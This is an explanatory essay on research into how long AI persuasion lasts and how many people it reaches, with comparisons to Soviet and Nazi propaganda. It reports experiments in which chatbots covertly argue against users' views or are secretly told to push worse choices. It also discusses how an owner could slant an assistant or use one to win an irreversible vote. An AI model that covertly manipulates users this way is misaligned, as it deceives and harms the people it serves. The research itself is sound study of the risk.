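The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues sent another survey to everyone the AI or the humans had tried to persuade. In the three experiments on policy opinions, 2,782 people answered, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, with a median gap of 10 months.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
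|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans' effect.

These shares don't establish that opinions changed by an AI last longer than those changed by humans. If the humans' effect had also shrunk to 14 per cent of its initial size, about 1 point would have remained, well within its margin of error. The AI's effect may have been detectable months later mainly because it was larger to begin with.

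The AI's effect faded proportionally no more than the humans' did, which counts against one reason for expecting it to fade unusually fast. People tend to keep an opinion longer if they thought carefully before adopting it, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left them little time to think of objections. Any remaining effect also makes it harder to argue that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months.

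Hackenburg and colleagues made their plans public before the original experiments, but not before this follow-up. People who answer a survey months later may also differ from those who don't. But people who had talked with the AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with a human, and the AI's lead remained after several checks for differences between those who returned and those who didn't.

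About four and a half months after the AI and the fundraising canvassers had asked people to give to Save the Children, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. A small lead might have survived, but probably no more than about a third of the original.

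For some purposes, it wouldn't matter if the effect faded. The charity kept the first donation, and people who sign a petition or vote in a referendum usually can't take it back after the argument wears off. An AI that persuaded people to give up control in one irreversible vote would need its effect to last only until the polls closed, although keeping people content with the result would require a far more durable effect.

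### Whether fading slows down

If a share *s* of an effect survived each month, the retention share after *t* months would be

$$R(t) = s^t$$

If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, about the figure in the 2025 experiments, 16 per cent would remain after two months and 0.01 per cent after ten. The AI's 12.9-point effect would by then have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. After five months, the shortest gap in the follow-up, it would have been about 0.13 points, still below the confidence interval for what Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

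The effect probably faded more slowly after the first few weeks. A fall from 40 per cent after one month to 14 per cent after ten would mean that, on average, about 89 per cent of the remaining effect survived each later month.

| Months after the conversation | 40% survives every month | 40% survives the first month, then 89% each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% |
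| 10 | 0.01% | 14% |

This is a rough reconstruction, because the two follow-ups came from different experiments. The 40 per cent figure is for GPT-4o, in conversations of about nine minutes across hundreds of issues. The 14 per cent figure is for several models, most of them newer, in conversations of about 14 minutes on ten policy proposals. If the newer models' effects faded less in the first month than GPT-4o's did, their later fading would have been faster than the table suggests. The margin of error on the 14 per cent figure is also wide, from 0.4 points (3 per cent of the original effect) to 3.3 points (26 per cent).

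An average effect could fade quickly and then slowly either because most participants return to their old view within weeks while a few keep the new one for good, or because everyone keeps a little of the change. A movement that needs committed supporters would benefit more from the first pattern, and a party fighting a close election might benefit from either. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers would need to survey the same people several times and report how individuals changed.

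### Why the conspiracy result lasted

The effect on conspiracy beliefs hardly changed over two months, while effects on policy opinions fell by more than half within one month. Perhaps changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in policy opinions. Someone who learns the ordinary explanation for something odd in a Moon landing photograph can remember it. An opinion on taxes depends on how much a person cares about several competing aims, and those priorities can shift back after the conversation.

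Many Republicans believed that US elections were fraudulent, and earlier attempts to change their minds with facts had failed. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of accurate, balanced information produced a lasting increase in their confidence in elections.

But corrections of factual beliefs often fade too. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) tested a fact-check of a claim from the 2017 British general election that immigration from the European Union was harming the National Health Service. Among 1,841 participants, the fact-check made beliefs more accurate at first, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) describes two experiments with nearly 7,000 people in which the benefits of fact-checks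 were also often temporary.

Costello and colleagues' explanation of why the AI worked might also explain why its effect lasted. The AI had each person's reasons for believing the theory and could rebut them one by one. After a general fact-check, someone may still have the reasons that originally convinced them, and those reasons can bring the old belief back. If the AI has rebutted them, fewer remain to revive the belief.

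It is less clear that this explains the difference from policy opinions, because the effects in those experiments faded even though people could state their objections and the AI could answer them. Belief in a conspiracy theory may depend on only a few pieces of evidence, whereas an opinion on immigration can rest on a lifetime of experience, party loyalty and moral values. In eight minutes, the AI may be able to answer most of the reasons for the conspiracy belief but only some of the reasons for the opinion on immigration.

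*Just the facts* describes an experiment designed to find out which features of the conspiracy conversations mattered. It had 1,297 participants and eight versions of the conversation, and belief still fell in most versions. The immediate effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on one style of conversation, but these results don't show what makes it last.

What people hear after a conversation with an AI could matter as much as the conversation itself. Newspapers, politicians and friends keep repeating both sides' arguments about taxes or immigration, and some of those arguments will pull a person back towards their old view. Few people hear much about whether the Moon landing was faked unless they look for it. When the subject does come up, most reliable sources agree with an AI that said the landing was real.

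An opposing message can quickly undo a new belief, as the corrections did in the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues. In the deep canvassing experiment, however, support for the law against discrimination survived opposing arguments. Believers in election fraud probably kept hearing about it from politicians and friends they trusted, so it would be useful to know whether the effect on them lasted as long as the effect on believers in less prominent theories.

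These explanations have different implications for propaganda. If the effect lasted because the AI's claims were true and fitted with everything else people could find out, a government promoting falsehoods couldn't count on its effects lasting as long. The two-month result comes from talking people out of conspiracy theories, not into them. But if the effect lasted because people rarely heard the other side, a government that controlled the press could create the same conditions for its own claims, true or false. It could also keep contrary arguments out of the AI systems its citizens used.

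An experiment could help show whether the effects of persuasion fade because people hear opposing arguments or would fade anyway. Researchers could have an AI change people's opinions on policy, then randomly assign some of them to hear opposing arguments over the following weeks. If the changes faded only in that group, competition would be the main cause, and a monopoly on propaganda would be a much greater advantage than existing experiments suggest. If they faded equally in both groups, even a government with a monopoly would have to keep repeating its message.

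### Repeated conversations

An AI assistant that someone uses every day can return to a subject, so its influence needn't depend on the person remembering one conversation for ten months. Repetition might only restore an effect that had faded, or it might shift the person's views further each time.

Suppose a conversation moves someone by *e* points, they have one every month, and each has the same effect. Just after the *n*th conversation, the total effect would be

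$$E_n = e\,\bigl(1 + R(1) + R(2) + \dots + R(n-1)\bigr)$$

If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, monthly 10-point conversations would produce a total of 14 points after the second and 15.6 after the third, and the total would never exceed about 16.7. But if fading slowed to 11 per cent a month after the first month, as in the table above, the total would reach about 36 points after twelve conversations, because the small remnants of earlier conversations would add up.

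The calculation almost certainly exaggerates what would happen in practice. An AI would soon run out of new arguments on the same subject, and someone who already agreed could not shift as far. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 results, each extra claim already seems to add less than the one before. People might also get bored, or notice that the AI kept returning to the same point and start to distrust it. But hearing an argument again could help them remember it, so later effects might fade more slowly than earlier ones.

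There is little direct evidence on how long the effects last. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Americans argued about politics with an AI in two sessions 14 days apart, on a different issue each time. Some argued for their own view while the AI took the other side. Their general tendency to see things from other people's perspectives, measured by a questionnaire, rose slightly in the first session but did not rise further in the second. By the end, it was not significantly higher than at the start.

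Others had to argue against their own view. In this group, the same tendency did not change significantly during either session but rose in the two weeks between them. This fits the idea that people go on thinking about arguments they have had to make themselves. However, Zhu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and their comparison group was only ten people who had written essays without an AI. The study also measured empathy, not agreement with the AI. It is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could keep strengthening support for one policy by returning to it.

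Hackenburg et al. and Lira Luttges et al. both say future research should test repeated conversations. For now, the best evidence of what years of repetition can do comes from Nazi schooling, whose effect was still visible more than half a century after the regime fell. An AI assistant could repeat a message as often as a school does, but adults who could also hear other views might not believe it for nearly as long.

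## Whether the persuasion reaches people

Unlike pupils in a school, adults can switch off a radio or close a chat window, and most would rather do something else than listen to a political argument. Propaganda's effect on a population therefore depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how far it moves them. If a share *q* of the population receives a message that moves them by *e* points on average, the whole population moves by

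$$E_{\text{pop}} = q\,e$$

The experiments with paid volunteers measure *e*. In real life *q* may be tiny, and then even a very persuasive AI changes little.

Dictatorships worked hard to raise *q*. The Nazi government had manufacturers build a cheap standard radio, the *Volksempfänger* or "people's receiver". It also had factories and offices stop work for important speeches and play them over loudspeakers. Soviet authorities wired homes and public squares with loudspeakers that could play only state programmes. Such measures could put people within earshot but couldn't make them pay attention. Members of the Soviet youth organisation, for example, attended meetings but barely listened to the resolutions they voted for.

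### Students with an uncensored internet

Lack of interest can also protect a government from its critics. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the economists Chen and Yang (2019) studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of them free tools to bypass Chinese internet censorship for 18 months, while the rest kept their censored access. For four of those months, they also encouraged some of the students with the tools to visit blocked Western news sites. They could see which foreign sites these students visited.

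Free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information. Students who received encouragement started reading it and continued after the encouragement ended.

What the students read changed their minds. According to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across the outcomes that Chen and Yang measured. If those outcomes followed a bell curve, that would be a shift of about 0.23 standard deviations. The students became more pessimistic about China's economic growth and more sceptical of the government's performance. They were also more likely to plan on graduate school abroad and to say they had taken money out of the stock market.

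The students passed only a little of this on to people around them. Chen and Yang built a simple model using the low demand and limited sharing, and it suggested that Chinese censorship might survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

University students in Beijing are probably more curious about politics than most people in China, which makes their lack of interest more striking. It was also easier to change than it looked, since four months of encouragement created a lasting habit. Someone who wanted to spread propaganda through AI might do well to start by getting people used to asking it about the news, without slanting the answers.

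### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In most AI experiments, researchers choose the subject and the participant has to discuss it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the AI has to wait for the subject to come up. He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

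Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a for-or-against question, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla's participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the open conversation moved them 9 points, about as far as conversations did in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

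The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, or it may have argued weakly when it had one, and the average effect fits either explanation. If the policy came up for only 9 or 10 of every 100 participants, and the chatbot moved them as far as the open conversation did, the average effect would be about 0.034. It would be the same if the policy came up for everyone and the chatbot moved each person about a tenth as far.

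Comparing only the people who raised the policy could show whether exposure was rare or the argument was weak. They were randomly assigned the covert chatbot or the unmodified one, and the covert chatbot behaved differently only once the policy came up, so the two groups should have been alike until then. A large difference in their views on the policy afterwards would mean that exposure was rare, and a small one would mean that the argument was weak.

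Part of the gap may also come from timing. The open conversation came at the end, and some of the covert arguments were probably weeks old by then. If their effects faded as fast as those of talking to GPT-4o, which shrank by about 60 per cent in a month, this could explain a twofold or threefold gap, but hardly a tenfold one.

Other experiments suggest that secrecy didn't weaken the argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues and found that people were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. In the conspiracy experiment in *Just the facts*, telling people the chatbot's aim made no detectable difference. On either result, hiding a chatbot's purpose should not make it less persuasive.

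*Just the facts* offers another reason why covert argument might be weak. Only removing the AI's facts clearly reduced its effect. A version that made about a third fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2, still worked. But a comment slipped into an answer about a mortgage has room for one or two facts, perhaps none, and a chatbot that said much more would reveal that it was trying to persuade.

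An AI can be effective at covertly steering people's choices when the conversation is already about the decision. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult an AI about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each choice had one good option and three worse ones, such as a product that would lock the buyer into a subscription. Some participants had a neutral adviser, while others had one secretly instructed to promote a worse option. Some of the secretly instructed advisers were also given a set of established influence tactics.

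*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that secretly instructed AI advisers made people's odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times as high. The share of people who preferred a worse option rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial choices and 20 in the emotional ones.

These participants had asked for advice on the subject the AI was meant to influence, and few of them probably had firm views about fitness trackers. Kalla's participants already had an opinion on the policy, and the chatbot argued against that opinion. The contrast makes rare exposure a plausible explanation for his result, but settled opinions could also explain some of it.

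### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns had chatbots discuss politics by text message with voters who were not being paid to listen. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one such chatbot, run by Ace Parsi, a Democrat in heavily Republican West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI". These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

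A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. Voters seldom reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign that told CBS News that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more.

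Out of 100,000 targets, then, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay for a long conversation. If the AI moved each person who stayed by 12.9 points, its average effect in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average opinion of all 100,000 would move by 0.02 to 0.04 points.

Other firms give higher reply rates. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. The texting company Subtext advertises a peak response rate of 4.77 per cent, nearly five times what it calls the industry standard. Both firms have an incentive to report high rates, but even by their figures most voters would not reply. The table applies the same 12.9 points to each case.

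| Who is moved | Share of targets | Average shift across all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations, campaign cited by Tadepalli | 0.17–0.34% | 0.02–0.04 points |
| Everyone who replied to that campaign | 1.7% | 0.22 points |
| Ten or more texts, Vector Political | 0.5–2% | 0.06–0.26 points |
| Everyone, as in an experiment | 100% | 12.9 points |

The estimate in the second row is almost certainly too high, because some of those people will have sent one annoyed reply and stopped. The other rows may be too high as well. The 12.9-point figure comes from paid volunteers discussing policies, while opinions of candidates moved only 2 to 3 points in the American election experiment. People who answer a candidate's text may also like the candidate already and not need converting.

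An ordinary advert does better than this. An advert with the 1.3-point effect of those Coppock and colleagues tested would match the first row by reaching only 2 to 3 per cent of voters, and a television campaign reaches far more.

The channel may be part of the problem. A woman in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats use digital marketing, said AI was not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". She thought texting could still raise turnout, which requires reaching supporters rather than opponents.

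An invitation to chat with an AI doesn't attract many people either. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9 per cent) were willing to talk about politics with an AI, which is in the same range as the texting figures. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that David Rand, whose experiments found some of the largest effects on voters, also considers it hard to get people to engage with a chatbot.

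### What election results can and can't reveal

Tadepalli also argues from the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. If the adverts had been very persuasive, he reasons, Republicans should have gained late in the race and beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

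This counts against a very large effect, but it is poor evidence against a small or moderate one, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the adverts. They would have finished four points below their polls if AI had gained them one point and unexpected Democratic turnout had lost them five, or if AI had done nothing and turnout had lost them four. The effect of the texting campaign above, a few hundredths of a point, would be too small to detect in either case.

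The argument also works only if the persuasion happened late in the campaign. Anyone AI persuaded in August to vote Republican would have said so to pollsters in October, so the polls would already have counted them. Most of the money in question also paid for videos and pictures, which can't answer anyone's objections. If AI-generated adverts fail, that is more like ordinary adverts failing than like a failure of the conversations that worked in experiments.

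Campaigns could settle the matter by choosing at random which voters their chatbots contact and comparing those voters with the rest, as in the 40 field experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed. They would have to include everyone they tried to contact, not only those who replied, or they would mistake existing differences between people who reply and people who don't for the chatbot's effect.

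Tadepalli's other evidence comes from foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on groups that used its models for covert propaganda covered five operations from several countries. On a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, none scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and the better ones may have escaped notice. But the groups it caught could produce as much text as they liked and still had almost no audience.

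### The sceptics' case and the cost of a persuaded voter

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher and a sceptic about AI misinformation, now accepts that AI persuades well in conversation. But in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. The hard parts, he writes, are getting someone's attention and then shifting a view they already hold. He argues that these obstacles will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad ones.

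*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will keep following little political news however much AI they use, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve on a large scale.

AI persuasion seems to cost less per voter than traditional campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. At that rate, $1 million would persuade roughly 13,500 to 21,000 voters, compared with 10,000 through traditional campaigning at $100 each.

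The estimate may already be out of date. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes the experiments that compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy. The chatbot ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Chen and colleagues have since found that newer models outperform campaign adverts. If such a model persuaded one and a half times as many of the people it talked to, and reaching them cost the same, the cost per person persuaded would fall to about $32 to $49.

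But a campaign can't work out from the price per voter how many voters it can persuade at that price. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who have a long conversation with the AI change sides, which is about the best that Chen and colleagues' AI achieved on average in their first experiment. At the reply rates in the campaign Tadepalli cites, texting 100,000 people would persuade 34 to 68 of them, and texting all 500,000 voters in a congressional district would persuade 170 to 340. A few congressional races have been closer than that, but most are not, and the campaign would have nobody left to text. Making the AI twice as persuasive would gain fewer votes than getting 5 per cent of people to talk to it.

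### When people open the chatbot themselves

These obstacles apply to persuaders who have to go looking for an audience. More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, and they start the conversations themselves. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used a chatbot and about 42 per cent of those users searched for information with it. That is about a fifth of all American adults, compared with the fraction of one per cent who had a long exchange with the campaign's chatbot.

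McQue reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information before the midterms, and that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. On Mercier's account, a persuader should prefer interested listeners, and someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for is one.

So a company or government that controlled a popular assistant would not have to work to reach people, which takes most of a campaign's effort. That makes Kalla's result look less reassuring. If one standard deviation is 25 points, his covert chatbot moved people by about 0.85 points, averaged over all the users assigned to it, including those with whom the subject may never have come up. That is 20 to 40 times the average shift from the texting campaign's long conversations. On the yes-or-no question, the shift was one percentage point, or 1.5 million people in an electorate of 150 million.

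A real propagandist would probably have a smaller effect. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so every participant started out disagreeing with it. Someone promoting a single policy would also reach many users who already supported it. If half of users did and their support didn't change, the average shift in favour would be about half as large. Kalla's participants had also agreed to use a chatbot for eight weeks, and people who rarely use one would give it fewer chances to persuade them. An effect this small is also hard to measure precisely, so multiplying it by the size of an electorate gives only a rough idea of the total effect.

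Kalla concludes that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. That is true of an assistant that waits for questions and that users are free to leave. But its owner could have it bring the subject up, for instance in a daily news summary, and press it as far as users would tolerate. A government could even require people to talk with an AI before they received a benefit or passed a course, much as the Nazis stopped work for speeches. People might pay as little attention to the conversation as they did to the speeches, although an AI could ask questions and notice when someone wasn't following.

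### Rival persuaders

How much users would put up with depends on what else they could use. Where several assistants compete, an owner who lectures people about politics may lose them to one who doesn't. Rival slants can also offset each other. If one assistant moves half the population one point to the left and another moves the other half one point to the right, average opinion doesn't change, although the two halves end up two points further apart. If one owner controlled both assistants and slanted them the same way, average opinion would move a full point.

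More generally, if persuaders on opposite sides reach shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of the population and move people by *e*₁ and *e*₂, the net shift is roughly

$$E_{\text{net}} = q_1 e_1 - q_2 e_2$$

Removing a rival can therefore help a persuader as much as becoming more persuasive, as it may have helped the Nazis when they took over German radio. The formula treats the two messages as independent, but in practice a rival's message can do more than subtract from the effect of the first. The corrections that Costello and colleagues tested left belief in conspiracy theories below its starting level, but participants had to read them. Outside an experiment, the people who most need a correction may never open the assistant that would provide it.

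Competition between chatbot companies may not give people a balance of views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which proposes giving users several chatbot personas instead of one, cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' views almost 50 per cent more often than other people do. Users also trust and prefer these chatbots. Companies competing for customers would then have a reason not to challenge users' opinions. That would make it hard for any one side to win people over, but it wouldn't expose them to the other side's case. According to the paper, hardly anyone has studied whether varied personas would help.

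Political parties are already competing over what ordinary chatbots say. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of how chatbots relayed each party's message before the midterms. The chatbots presented the Republican economic argument, about producing more energy and cutting the cost of government, as a coherent story, but their versions of the Democratic arguments were "fragmented". According to the study, this was because models reproduce a message better when a party frames it the same way in its campaign material, official records and the press.

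A party in a democracy can't easily arrange that, because its opponents and independent journalists also write about it. A government that controls the press and official records can, and it might even influence an assistant built in another country. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* says AI's political effects are likely to be among the greatest where a state controls AI development and could build its preferred account into the technology. A 虎嗅网 article says a small effect per conversation could give a company great power if its AI became the way people searched, shopped and followed politics, though it also warns that people have exaggerated the influence of every new medium.

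Slant in a single controlled assistant would also be harder to detect. When there are competing assistants, a journalist can ask three of them the same question and notice that one answers differently, and researchers can compare the users of one with the users of another. If everyone in the country received the same slant, these comparisons would be impossible there, and a shift of a point or two a year would look like ordinary change in public opinion.

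## Whether people distrust the source

Someone who hears a message in full may still dismiss it because of who sent it. A Soviet reader had an obvious reason to doubt *Pravda*'s report of a record harvest, since the Communist Party owned the newspaper and wanted to look successful. Psychologists call this source discounting, which means giving a message less weight because its sender seems biased or self-interested.

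Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives the weight that a report deserves:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false})}$$

The last fraction is how much more likely the source is to make the report if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks a good harvest and a bad one equally likely. An independent newspaper reports a good harvest after 90 per cent of good harvests and 10 per cent of bad ones, so its report should raise her confidence in a good harvest from 50 to 90 per cent. A party newspaper reports a good harvest after every good one and 90 per cent of bad ones, so its report should raise it only to about 53 per cent. But if the party newspaper reports a bad harvest, she should believe it, because it never does so after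 a good one.

### Rumour, foreign radio and soldiers' letters

Soviet citizens joked that there was no truth in *Pravda* ("Truth") and no news in *Izvestia* ("News"), the two main newspapers. In 1953, Raymond Bauer and David Gleicher reported from the Harvard interviews with Soviet refugees that educated refugees had often used rumour to check and interpret the official news, while peasants, who saw fewer newspapers, were more likely to rely on rumour instead. The refugees had reasons to disparage the Soviet press, but the habit of checking outlasted Stalin. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet television did not report it until the evening of 28 April, and then only in a few sentences. Many people learned more from Western radio and from friends.

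Germans also lost trust in official news during the war. In October 1941 the Nazi press chief, Otto Dietrich, announced that the war in the east was already decided in Germany's favour. A year later Hitler said that nobody would drive the Germans from Stalingrad. When the army there surrendered in early 1943, German radio reported that the soldiers had died fighting, but about 90,000 of them were prisoners. Kershaw's *The "Hitler Myth"* (1987) uses the regime's secret opinion reports to trace the loss of trust that followed. Germans compared the official news with soldiers' letters, rumours and foreign broadcasts, even though listening to foreign stations had been a crime since 1939.

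Defeat would have depressed Germans even if the radio had reported it honestly, so these reports can't show how much of the change came from distrust. Distrust also didn't bring down the government. Most Germans kept working and fighting until 1945, just as most Soviet citizens kept obeying the party even though they doubted its newspapers.

### When a message outlives its source

The effect of distrusting a source might also wear off. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They attributed the submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to *Pravda* for others. Across all the subjects, about 23 per cent of readers, on balance, moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7 per cent when they didn't. Four weeks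 later, both figures were between 12 and 14 per cent.

Hovland had earlier named this the sleeper effect. People seem to remember the arguments but stop connecting them with their source. In a 1953 follow-up experiment, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people who the speaker had been, and the gap between trusted and distrusted speakers came back.

Later experiments gave mixed support for the effect. The gap between two sources can close simply because the trusted one loses its advantage. In 1974 Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald tested the stronger claim, that a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time, and found no such rise in seven experiments. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and two colleagues reported 17 further experiments in which they could produce the rise reliably, but mainly when people took in the arguments before learning why they should distrust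 them. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín reached a similar conclusion.

Pratkanis and his colleagues explained the rise by supposing that the arguments and the reason for distrust fade at different speeds. If the arguments are initially worth *M* points, distrust takes away *D* points, and shares *a* and *b* of each survive every week, the net effect after *t* weeks is

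$$E(t)=M\,a^{t}-D\,b^{t}$$

The table uses made-up values. The effect of the arguments starts at 10 points and shrinks by 10 per cent each week, while the effect of distrust starts at 8 points and shrinks by half each week.

| Weeks | Arguments | Distrust | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | −1.0 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 4.3 |

The sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time, requires distrust of the source to fade faster than the message's influence. If both faded at the same speed, the net effect would only shrink. People who know in advance that a source is biased may also reject its arguments as they read, leaving little influence to emerge later. *Pravda* readers were usually in this position, since they saw the newspaper's name before the article and again the next day. The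 sleeper effect therefore probably did little for openly official propaganda. It could matter more for an AI that people trusted for years before they learned what its owner had been doing.

### Labels on AI-written messages

Researchers can test whether people discount AI by giving everyone the same text and changing only the supposed author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues did this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

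The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made them 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points). Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the result doesn't come from people ignoring it. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

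Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, and messages that relied on evidence and expert opinion. A label might matter more for an emotional appeal. The study's label also disclosed only that a machine had written the text. *Pravda*'s readers distrusted it because of who controlled it and what those in control wanted, and an "AI-generated" label gives no information about either.

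Other experiments have found that people respond less favorably to messages they think came from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites research in which an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of false health claims, though strong arguments partly made up for it. Some of this research measured people's ratings of the messages, not changes in their opinions.

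Even a label identifying the source as a political opponent may matter less than expected. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, 3,231 British and American participants read replies to their views on the issue most important to them. They were no less open to other views when the reply came from a supporter of the other party, but evidence and a respectful tone made them more open.

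### Whether people argue back

AI could even have an advantage over human speakers. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments in which Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people a message against their own position on a policy. Everyone read the same text, written by the researchers, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from people.

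In the first two experiments, people were more receptive to the opposing argument when they believed it came from AI. In the third they were more willing to share it and to look for more information, and in the fourth they felt less hostile towards the other side. They thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. These results mainly concern people's willingness to listen to an argument, which they may still reject.

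One of the main ways people resist a message is by thinking up objections to it, which psychologists call counter-arguing, and in a conversation they can voice those objections. Geoff Tomaino and a colleague told participants that they were talking either with a chatbot or with another participant, about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's opinion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people who thought they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

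He thinks this is because people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in its programming. If that is why people argued less, they were more open to what the AI wrote because they didn't see it as having a mind of its own. But few people care much about when to exercise, and people might defend a political loyalty even against an opponent they thought they couldn't persuade.

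In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people also moved further towards their opponent's position when they believed the opponent was an AI. According to the magazine Reason, the researchers suggested that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. However, the researchers did not randomly assign what people believed about their opponent. Participants might have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good, and changed their minds for the same reason.

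An experiment on health found the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew their partner was an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants who knew it was an AI saw it as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom, but the researchers found no clear difference in how much the two groups argued back.

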